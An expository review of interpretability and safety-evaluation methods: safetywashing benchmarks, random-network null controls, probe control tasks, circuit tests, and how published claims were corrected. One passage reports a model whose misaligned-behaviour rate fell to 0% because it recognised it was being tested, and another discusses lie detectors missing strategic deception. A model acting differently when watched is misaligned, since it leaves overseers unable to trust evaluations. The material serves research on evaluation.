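A model can score well on an unlearning test without having forgotten anything, and it can score well on many other safety benchmarks just by being more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting such capability gains as progress on safety, and it proposes a way to detect this.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and commonsense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it is its *capabilities score*.

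They then ranked the models by this score and again by a safety benchmark, reversing benchmarks where necessary so that higher always means safer. The rank correlation between the two lists is 1 if they have the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. For n models without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

If both lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The general tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.4 as low.

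| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
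| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing" (2024) found that around half of the safety benchmarks tested tracked general ability. One of them was ETHICS, which two of the paper's researchers, Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks, had helped create.

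The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, can improve when a model becomes more accurate but no better calibrated. It is the sum of a calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy, and a second term that depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, and another is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. A lower Brier score is better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.201 for calibration error alone.

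A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues reply that if ordinary progress will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse as models grow. This is good advice, but it assumes that the trend across current models will continue. Safety training may also contribute to the correlation, if the companies with the most capable models do the most of it. That can't fully explain the result for TruthfulQA, because its correlation was still 0.697 among base models, which haven't been trained as assistants.

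Including QuALITY is more debatable. Researchers use it in experiments where a weaker judge supervises a stronger model, and they don't necessarily treat a model's raw score as a sign of safety. The correlation shows that the raw score would be a poor measure of safety, but it doesn't refute the experiments.

A low or negative correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. WMDP is the clearest example. More capable models know more hazardous facts, so scaling up a model doesn't improve its score, and Ren and colleagues judge the benchmark generally not prone to safetywashing. But a method can still score well by hiding knowledge instead of removing it, as RMU did.

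Ren and colleagues asked the makers of new safety benchmarks to report how closely the scores correlate with general ability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and still found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They recommend that developers work out what a benchmark can and can't measure and use measurement theory to connect its scores to the real world.

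## Checks that exposed the errors, and what they miss

Researchers exposed the errors described in the earlier sections with checks that each address one of five questions. Would the method find the same thing in a system that lacks it? Does something simpler do as well? Does the result survive a planted distraction, new data or a new random seed? Does the method recover an answer that the researchers already know? Does it help with a task they chose in advance? Some methods appear in the table more than once because different people checked them in different ways.

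| Question | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Found where it is absent? | Saliency maps | Some barely change with random weights |
| | Sparse autoencoders | Latents look readable in random networks too |
| | Subspace patching | Stronger effect in a layer with random weights |
| | Unlearning scores | A name filter that forgets nothing passes |
| Simpler method as good? | Contrast-consistent search | Principal component analysis nearly matches it |
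| | Removing gender bias with latents | Deleting gendered words works about as well |
| | Safety benchmarks | General ability predicts about half of them |
| Survives a change? | Contrast-consistent search | Finds "Banana" or Alice's opinion |
| | Neuron names | Theme changes with the dataset |
| | Sparse autoencoders | A new seed gives many different latents |
| | Automatically found circuits | New samples of data give different circuits |
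| | Unlearning | Training on other facts brings answers back |
| Recovers a known answer? | Sparse autoencoders | Good reconstruction, few true features |
| Helps on a fixed task? | Causal tracing | Doesn't show where to edit a fact |
| | Sparse autoencoders | Linear probes detect harmful requests better |

Agreement between runs can't rule out a consistent mistake. Principal component analysis has no random starting point, so it gives the same answer every time, but on Chinchilla it still sorted film reviews by the word "Banana". A test with a known answer covers only the artificial system researchers built, and a method that does well there may offer no improvement on a real language model.

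### Comparing a result with random networks

Suppose a probe on a trained network separates harmful from harmless requests with 78% accuracy on 1,000 new requests, half of them harmful. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the probe is nearly 18 standard errors better than chance. Luck can't explain that, but training may not explain it either. To find out, a researcher builds 99 networks with the same architecture and random weights, trains a probe on each in exactly the same way, and records the accuracies. Say that they average 73%, and that six of the 99 reach 78% or more. Then

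p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + all random networks) = (1 + 6) / (1 + 99) = 0.07

If training had made no difference, the trained network would be like one more random draw, equally likely to take any place in a ranking of 100, so it would land in the top seven 7% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the researcher can't claim that training put the information there. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one of the draws. Without it, someone whose 20 random networks all scored lower would report a p-value of zero instead of 1/21 (about 0.048).

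*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper first released in December 2025, proposes this test for interpretability methods in general. The salmon scan behind the paper's name contributed to a wider reassessment in neuroscience, including a study in which research groups given the same data and question reached different results.

The researchers ran their own version of the salmon study on a BERT model with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the 5% threshold, and a simple probe beat chance. As in the salmon study, they didn't correct for testing many points at once, though this time they left the correction out on purpose. Correcting would probably make the correlations disappear. It would not remove a harder kind of error,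 in which an effect is large compared with guessing but not compared with a random network.

To look for that error, they ran the full test on three probing tasks, each time with 100 random networks:

- *Sentiment.* On 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks.
- *Parts of speech.* Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always giving the commonest answer.
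- *Places.* Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia-160M. The vectors that represent words at the model's input already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly, and by the last layers the difference was clear.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and 1,000 sentences may be too few to confirm a moderate advantage. As with autoencoders, random networks probably do well because they pass their input along, and a word like "awful" reveals the sentiment.

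The result also depends on which parts of the network are randomised. In the places task, the researchers kept the input vectors and randomised only the layers above them, which tested what those layers add. Randomising everything tests whether training matters at all. Other controls include rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels and using an early checkpoint from training. Several of these need little compute even for large models, so compute is a weak excuse for leaving them out.

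### Four ways for an explanation to fail

In the same paper, the researchers separate four failures that people often lump together as "fragility":

- *Estimation error* is variation that comes from limited data, random seeds or arbitrary settings, as when resampled data give a different circuit.
- *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly. Explanations of single neurons may suffer from this if single neurons are the wrong units.
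- *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between measurement and claim* means that the measured quantity isn't the one the claim is about, as can happen with a probe's accuracy.

Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and random networks expose much of the mismatch, but neither helps much with non-identifiability, which the researchers consider the deepest problem.

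They illustrate it with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1, so the output always equals X. Someone looking for a circuit can set B to zero and find that A alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, or set A to zero and find the same for B. The two circuits are equally faithful and equally small, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't settle which one to pick, and each leaves out one of the network's two working paths. A comparison with random networks wouldn't help, because both paths really exist.

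A better experiment is to set A to 1 while X is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. The circuit that contains both A and B predicts every such result correctly. The right experiment is obvious in this example, but finding it is an open problem in large networks, where backup paths may operate only in some contexts.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed by learning the answers itself, using little from the activations except the identity of each word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a *control task*, which used the same 45 labels but gave each word one at random that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog"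 might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's 0.1-point lead on parts of speech may have come from its greater capacity to memorise. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 kept its accuracy at 97.2% and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

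Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about where a model represents something. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second-layer probes were more selective, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help probes on that layer memorise.

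Control tasks assume that the activations contain nothing that helps a probe learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on this. A probe that works through prompts scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the researchers' other tests suggested that it was the most selective. They argue that random labels don't guarantee that the activations lack the information needed for the control task.

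A control task also has to target the right shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when the researchers patch it in. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how early the activation came. The researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same step, which keeps the effect of position but removes any other link between activation and label. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls. Random labels for each word, as in the ELMo experiment, would not have tested for this shortcut.

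### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

For circuits, the natural null model is a random selection of connections from the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built this comparison into two of five tests. The other three are stricter and ask whether a circuit is ideal:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs. The researchers allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
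- *Independence:* once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should contain no information about the full model's score.
- *Minimality:* every connection should matter. The researchers added a random path to the circuit and removed a connection from it, many times over, to learn how much an unnecessary connection changes the score. They then compared each of the circuit's own connections with those changes.

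The study tested six circuits. Two came from networks into which people had written the algorithm by hand, so the right circuit was known. Both passed all three strict tests, which shows that a correct circuit can pass them. Researchers had found the other four circuits in trained models. Of these, the circuit for continuing a repeated sequence passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit for naming a later year passed none.

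The circuits did better on the two flexible tests. In one, Shi and colleagues checked whether the published circuit imitated the model better than at least 90% of 100 random circuits. The indirect-object circuit did, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections, so it is far from an arbitrary piece of the network. However, the researchers could remove about 20% of its connections without much effect, and about half of the connections in the circuit that names a later year.

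The strict tests need careful interpretation. The equivalence test counts wins but not their size, so a circuit that is always slightly worse than the full model fails completely. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they detect no difference, which is easier with less data, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real difference. Their fifth test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one. Oddly, for two circuits, including the indirect-object one, replacing every activation in the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This happened when the replacements came from an altered sentence but not when they were zeros, and they conclude that this damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

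### Testing thousands of latents at once

The minimality test examines many connections, so a 5% threshold for each would produce false alarms by chance. Shi and colleagues used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 connections, each one must pass at 0.0005. This correction becomes impractical for sparse autoencoders. With 32,000 latents, about 1,600 useless ones would pass a 5% threshold by luck, but the corrected threshold would be about 0.0000016, and a comparison with random networks would need about 640,000 networks to reach it.

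Geneticists face the same problem when they test thousands of genes, and often accept a few false findings as long as they know roughly how many. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false findings among everything selected. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, November 2025) applied *knockoffs*, a method for limiting this rate, to latents. For each latent, the method creates a fake copy that correlates with the other latents as the original does but contains no extra information about the label, here whether a film review is positive. A classifier then trains on the originals and the copies together. Each latent's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its copy's weight.

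A useless latent is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so its W is equally likely to be negative or positive. The number of latents with a strongly negative W therefore estimates how many useless latents have a strongly positive one. If 50 latents have a W of 0.2 or more and 4 have a W of −0.2 or less, the estimated share of false findings is (1 + 4)/50, or 10%. The method picks the lowest threshold at which this share is within the target.

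Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of a public autoencoder for Pythia-70M and kept 129 of them at a target false discovery rate of 10%. He concludes that about a quarter of the latents encode sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The test doesn't support the claim about the rest, because it limits false findings but not missed ones. The classifier also tends to drop a latent when another latent already supplies the same information.

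The first half is also weaker than it sounds. The guarantee holds only if the copies imitate the latents accurately, but Enkhbayar drew the copies from a bell curve, and latents are often exactly zero. He used one small model, one layer and one random seed. A latent can also pass because it is associated with sentiment, even if it plays no part in the model's computation. For example, a latent that detects "awful" would pass, and autoencoders find latents like that in random networks as well. Estimating the false findings is a sound idea, but this study only demonstrates it and is not yet evidence about autoencoders in general.

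### What a null control can't establish

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) concerns the tests that automated research systems use to accept their own findings. The researchers looked for tests that accept empty findings, and for tests that reject every empty finding but still provide little information about the findings they accept.

Their clearest example of the first comes from physics. Scientists often replace a complicated system with a few variables, and one standard requirement is that the variables' current values are enough to predict their future values. The researchers replaced every state of a system with the number zero. Zero stays zero, so the prediction is perfect, even though the description contains no information about the system. This description passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because the computer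 ran into undefined values. Collecting more data wouldn't expose the problem, because the prediction would still be perfect.

They then added a second requirement, that the description must preserve certain measurable quantities chosen beforehand. This rejected the zero description on all 129 systems. On 24 artificial systems with known answers, the original requirement had accepted 47 of 72 empty descriptions. The two requirements together rejected all 72 and accepted all 24 correct descriptions. But when a program had to find the description itself, only 17 of 24 passed, and on the real chaotic systems it found no useful description that passed.

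*Centered kernel alignment*, a common score for comparing networks, has the same fault. It measures how similar two sets of activations are. Researchers might use it to support a claim that a particular mapping translates one network's activations into another's, but the score doesn't depend on the mapping, so a randomly rotated mapping that translates nothing correctly gets the same score. On Pythia models, a test that accepted either a high score or accurate translation passed 12 of 20 false mappings. The researchers then changed an activation in one network, used the mapping to make the corresponding change in the other, and compared the effects on the two outputs. This second test rejected all the false mappings and accepted the genuine one in all four settings.

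The second fault appeared with sparse autoencoders. The researchers linked each latent to the next word that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and accepted the latent if that word was more than four times as common as usual. This test rejected all 16 fakes, including random directions and scrambled latents. They then ablated the accepted latents and checked whether the model got worse at predicting the linked word in particular. The ablations supported the link for 45% of the 405 latents they could test, compared with 0.5% of other latents that were about equally active.

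So the word test does find something real, and it rejected every fake, but more than half of the latents it accepted had no support from ablation. Those latents aren't necessarily wrong, because the ablation test also misses real effects. In the two settings with the smaller model, it detected 90% of the directions built to affect a known word and supported 40% of the latents. In the two with the larger model, directions built the same way often had the wrong effect, so the test isn't validated there. Activating latents where they are normally silent supported 65% of them.

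The 16 fakes were also easy to reject. None came from an autoencoder trained on a random network, the control that readable latents had failed in earlier work. A null control tests only against the kinds of fake its designers think of, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose these 16 themselves and that rejecting them doesn't guarantee rejecting others.

### A practical task as a check

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a different safeguard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They advise researchers to choose a *North Star*, a concrete goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task on today's models that gives measurable feedback on progress towards it. If success at the task wouldn't make researchers more confident that they are progressing towards the goal, it is the wrong task. The task can be a benchmark, but it can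 also be uncovering a goal that someone has hidden in a model, or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. Researchers can explore without a task first, but the team suggests that they look for one to test their findings after about two weeks at most.

The advice came from the team's own experience. They spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction and sparsity of autoencoders, and later judged that this had taught them little, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would make possible. They learned more from testing latent probes on unfamiliar prompts, because those tests could show that a prediction about a practical task was wrong, which a reconstruction score can't do.

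The DeepMind team also cites Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising that it was in a test. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind team says that in work like this it is hard to show that the new behaviour is what the model would do outside a test, rather than a side effect of altering its activations.

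Some researchers think the approach would steer people away from the most important science. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what use their theories would have, and they would have done worse if they had considered only work likely to prove useful within ten years. Others answer that most progress comes from modest improvements with clear feedback. The DeepMind team calls the full reverse-engineering of networks one bet among several, and argues only that an additional researcher would probably do more good working on practical tasks.

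Another objection is that people can game a proxy task, knowingly or not. The team raise this themselves and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a usefulness score can be as misleading as any other if nobody compares it with a null model or reports its uncertainty.

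The DeepMind team recommends that researchers keep trying to break their own proxy tasks, test them on different data, and replace a task that no longer tracks the goal. Testing on different data works where such data exist, but for the lie detector it would require examples of strategic deception that researchers can label with confidence, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field doesn't have them.

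## Who made the corrections and how long they took

Google DeepMind's team wants researchers to keep trying to break their own tests, but in the cases covered so far, other people usually broke them. The table gives the month each claim first appeared and the month someone published a result against it. Most of the dates are for preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

| Claim | Correction | Who corrected it | Where | Months |
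|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shows where to edit a fact, February 2022 | Hase and colleagues, January 2023 | Other researchers | Preprint | 11 |
| CCS finds what a model knows, December 2022 | Roger, March 2023 | Another researcher, with the authors' help | Forum post | 3 |
| The same claim about CCS | Farquhar and colleagues, December 2023 | Another laboratory | Preprint | 12 |
| Trained directions show where a model holds information, March 2023 | Makelov and colleagues, November 2023 | Other researchers | Preprint | 8 |
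| Autoencoders find a model's features, October 2023 | Chanin and colleagues, September 2024 | Other researchers | Preprint | 11 |
| A model can forget Harry Potter, October 2023 | Lynch and colleagues, February 2024 | Other researchers | Preprint | 4 |
| Unlearning removes hazardous knowledge, March 2024 | Łucki and colleagues, September 2024 | Other researchers | Preprint | 6 |
| Autoencoder latents steer large models, May 2024 | The *AxBench* team, January 2025 | A rival group | Preprint | 8 |
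| Autoencoders make better probes, late 2024 | Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 | The same people | Forum post and preprint | A few |

Five of the eight corrections by other people came within eight months, and the slowest took a year. The true delays may be shorter, because critics often raise an objection in a comment or an informal post before they write a paper. But the table makes the field look better than it is, because it leaves out errors that nobody has caught and because people sometimes carry on as before after a correction, as some have with the WMDP scores for unlearning.

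Some of the corrections are disputed. The group behind distributed alignment search replied to Makelov and colleagues after two months, and sixteen months after *AxBench*, Jørgensen and Hansen recovered part of the claim about steering.

Nine rows are too few to support a general rate, and they aren't independent, because some people worked on more than one of the corrections. Fabien Roger tested CCS and later tested unlearning with Deeb. Neel Nanda worked on the critique of subspace patching, the probing study and DeepMind's negative results.

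### Teams that corrected themselves

The first post on autoencoder probes by Kantamneni, Engels and their colleagues came out of a two-week sprint under Nanda's mentorship. Across more than 60 datasets and a range of training sizes, autoencoder probes beat the best of five ordinary classifiers 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. When a large share of the training labels was wrong, they beat logistic regression on more than 60% of the datasets. The researchers concluded that the probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. In February 2025 the team added a notice to the post saying that their results were now "substantially more negative" and that the probes were not a useful addition.

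In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels explain that they had compared the best test scores on the datasets with wrong labels. When they chose by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably pick the better method, so they think the earlier wins were probably luck. They had also believed that only autoencoder probes could uncover faults in a dataset, until Nanda suggested trying ordinary probes as a sanity check. They write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" until they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

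One commenter thought the new conclusion was too strong because the team took all the activations from one layer. If the model represents a concept in a few clean directions at a different layer, an autoencoder probe may find few useful features at the chosen one, while an ordinary probe can still combine many weakly related features. Someone replied that this was fair in principle but probably wouldn't change much.

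At DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave their own line of research a lower priority in March 2025. By their own account, they had already used more than a fifth of the compute OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 on the collection of autoencoders they released publicly in 2024. Their results on harmful requests were only one of the reasons for the change, and members of the team disagreed about how much weight that experiment deserved. The team thought the field had somewhat over-invested in autoencoders, and said they might return if someone made real progress on the main faults. This was a change of priorities, not a retraction, so I have left it out of the table.

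Burns made a much smaller correction, to the histogram in the CCS paper that showed only training data. The paper didn't say so, and Roger learned it by asking Burns. In his reply under *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Burns called it a good catch and said that he and his colleagues had forgotten to mention it, had already fixed the conference version, and would soon fix the preprint. In his defence, he said that a method without labels can always train on the new questions. A commenter disagreed, saying that most papers on learning without labels do have a test set, and that the difference between the training and test results showed why.

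### Outsiders who raised doubts early

A blogger spotted a weakness in CCS while the paper was still a recent preprint. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* describes how normalisation could fail to hide whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No". Suppose a feature is 1 when a text ends in "Yes" and −1 when it ends in "No", except that 1% of the values are flipped. The "Yes" texts then average 0.98, and subtracting that average leaves 0.02 for an ordinary "Yes" text and −1.98 for a flipped one. The "No" texts mirror this, so the sign still reveals the ending 99% of the time. A probe could therefore, in principle, answer "Yes" to almost every question and still have a low loss.

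The blogger also expected the problem that the Google team later stressed, and suggested that a model good at role-play might have hundreds of truth-like features instead of a few.

When the blogger emailed Burns about normalisation, Burns replied that in practice the method seemed to work and not to find odd features like this one, which satisfied the blogger. A year after the preprint, Farquhar and colleagues published experiments in which CCS did find odd features, such as whether the word "Banana" had been added. The blogger's worry was mostly right, but the blogger ran no experiment, and Burns's reassurance was reasonable given the results he had.

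Stephen Casper was even quicker, publishing his criticism of Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, the work behind Golden Gate Claude, on the day it came out in May 2024. About two weeks earlier, he had made ten predictions about the paper. A question on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, reproduces them in full. He gave a 99% chance that the paper would show examples that look coherent to a human reader, 95% that it would edit hand-picked latents, and 80% that it would include a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task.

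The other seven predictions were about results that would show autoencoders competing with other methods, and he gave each a 5% to 25% chance. For example, Anthropic might find a harmful behaviour and remove it by ablating latents, or use high reconstruction error to flag unusual inputs. It might also make edits chosen at random from a fact-editing paper, so that nobody could pick ones that suited the autoencoder.

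Only the three likely things happened. Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it didn't, where p is the probability he had assigned. The total was −0.74, because his probabilities added up to 3.74 and the paper did three things. I think this score is less damning than it sounds, because if the ten predictions were independent, his probabilities implied about a one in three chance that none of the seven harder things would happen.

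His main argument, which doesn't depend on the score, was that Anthropic had shown striking examples but not that autoencoders beat another method at a task chosen beforehand. He also objected that it used sweeping phrases such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" and didn't mention earlier work on interpretability illusions, including that of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Anthropic doesn't put this research through peer review, which might have caught these problems, and it promotes each paper heavily. He called the experiments brilliant but had begun to wonder whether some of the work was better explained by publicity than by safety.

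Some commenters corrected Casper in turn. He had linked Anthropic's publicity to a policy memo claiming that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem of AI models. They pointed out that the memo came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm, and that Anthropic's researchers had said clearly that much remained to be done. Casper thought this was basically fair, but he still suspected that broad claims in papers contribute to such misconceptions.

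Another commenter asked why steering didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that Anthropic had chosen edits that suited its latents and hadn't compared them with anything. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult because an autoencoder needs so much compute before anyone can make the first edit.

The Manifold question was whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten things by 26 May 2025 on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet, and it resolved as "no". This is weak support for Casper, because eight was a high bar and the person who set the question presumed the answer when nobody argued otherwise. He was also not a determined opponent of the method. Later in 2024 he wrote that the market's 63% estimate that autoencoders would beat baselines on some practical task within a year was too low.

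### What the critics needed

Casper had only the paper to go on. Most of the people in the table could run the method themselves, which depended largely on what the original researchers had released. In computer vision, too, many published defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer) failed when other researchers tested them.

Roger worked from the original CCS code, and the CCS researchers answered many of his questions. He found major bugs in both released versions and published a modified copy for others to use. Without the code, he could have written the method from scratch, but then any disagreement with the original results might have come from his version. The figure would probably have gone uncorrected without the code, because readers couldn't tell from the paper which data the figure showed.

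Public models mattered most for unlearning, because the decisive tests involved training the altered model further, which requires its weights. If Li and colleagues had kept their model private, the evidence that it had lost the knowledge would have been a low score on their own benchmark and a few failed jailbreaks. Hase and colleagues also needed a public model, since they edited hundreds of facts inside GPT-J.

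Outside researchers couldn't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet because they lacked access to the model's internals, so *AxBench* tested autoencoders on Google's open Gemma models. The results are good evidence about the method, but they don't rule out that autoencoders do better on larger models.

Forum posts let people publish findings that didn't amount to a paper. Smith and colleagues describe their post as research notes that didn't suit a paper, and Roger's post and the probing team's first retreat are similar. The optimistic post about probes also appeared on a forum. Informal publishing speeds up both mistakes and corrections, but adding a notice to the top of a post is much easier than changing a conference paper.

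A correction also needs someone who wants to spend months on another group's method. Some of the critics were rivals. Nanda helped write the critique of distributed alignment search. A year later, members of the group behind that method built *AxBench*, a benchmark on which autoencoders, the main subject of Nanda's own team, did badly. The group included its own method in the comparison, so it had an interest in the result, but anyone could rerun the test. Other critics hoped to use the method they tested, like the Google team that tested CCS. I suspect that the methods most likely to go unchecked are the ones nobody wants to use or compete with, though there are no examples to confirm this, since a flaw in an unchecked method would not have been found.

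### Whether proponents correct faster

A method's proponents should be able to correct it sooner than anyone else, since they have the code, the data and the unpublished failures. The probing team reversed itself in a few months, while other people in the table typically took eight. Proponents also correct many mistakes that nobody else sees. Kantamneni and Engels's account of being fooled several times is unusual, because a team that finds such a mistake before publishing normally leaves no record of it. The public record therefore probably understates how often and how quickly proponents catch their own errors.

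Alternatively, proponents may correct themselves only when they have little to lose. Most of the evidence fits this explanation too. Burns conceded points about a caption and a baseline but defended the idea behind CCS. The probing team gave up the result of a two-week sprint and got a major conference paper out of the negative result. When Makelov and colleagues challenged a method central to its inventors' work, the inventors defended it.

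DeepMind's decision is the best counterexample. The team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and its leader, Neel Nanda, was publicly known for them. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga attributes much of the topic's popularity to Nanda's charisma and to how many excitable young people he was mentoring. But DeepMind hadn't invented the method, its researchers could move to other projects in the same laboratory, and they changed course after other groups had published negative results.

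I think how much a correction required proponents to give up explains the record better than speed does. The two explanations are compatible, though, since proponents could be the quickest to fix small errors and the slowest to give up a central idea. Three episodes are too few to settle the question, especially since Nanda was involved in two.

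## Results that held up and results that shrank

Some celebrated results have survived serious testing, and others have held up only in part. This report includes them because readers can't tell from a list of failures alone whether the failed results shared something that the successful ones lacked.

### Induction heads

Suppose a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two attention heads in different layers help it continue with "sat":

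1. The earlier head copies information from each word to the next one, so the activation at "sat" records that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", the later head, called an *induction head*, looks back for a word that came after "cat" and finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" forward, which makes the model more likely to write it.

Induction heads follow a rule that works for any pair of words. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests for them with repeated random sequences, where the model's knowledge of English can't help. A head qualifies if it attends to whatever followed the current item the last time that item appeared, and makes the model more likely to predict the same thing again.

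Olsson and colleagues also suggested, more broadly, that induction heads might be responsible for most *in-context learning* in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts better. The team studied 34 models during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Induction heads appeared early in training, just when in-context learning improved sharply, and removing them from small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the team called its case "preliminary and indirect".

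Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) of a text than the 50th. Most researchers use the term for *few-shot learning*, in which a model sees a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and then does the next one. Olsson and colleagues chose their measure because it doesn't depend on which tasks are chosen.

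In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output encodes the task shown by the examples in the prompt. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads of each kind didn't overlap, but function-vector heads usually had fairly high induction scores too. Ablating the strongest induction heads can therefore also remove heads that carry the task.

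When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell only about as much as when they ablated random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot. By Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models.

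*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compared ablating the top 1% or 3% of induction heads in two larger models with ablating the same number of random heads. That control can't separate induction heads from function-vector heads, because a random selection will contain few function-vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) has since found the same split between the two measures in three more models.

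The finding that induction heads copy earlier patterns in a text has held up. The broader claim that they account for most in-context learning has some support for prediction late in a text, but it fails for few-shot learning in larger models.

### Probes as monitors

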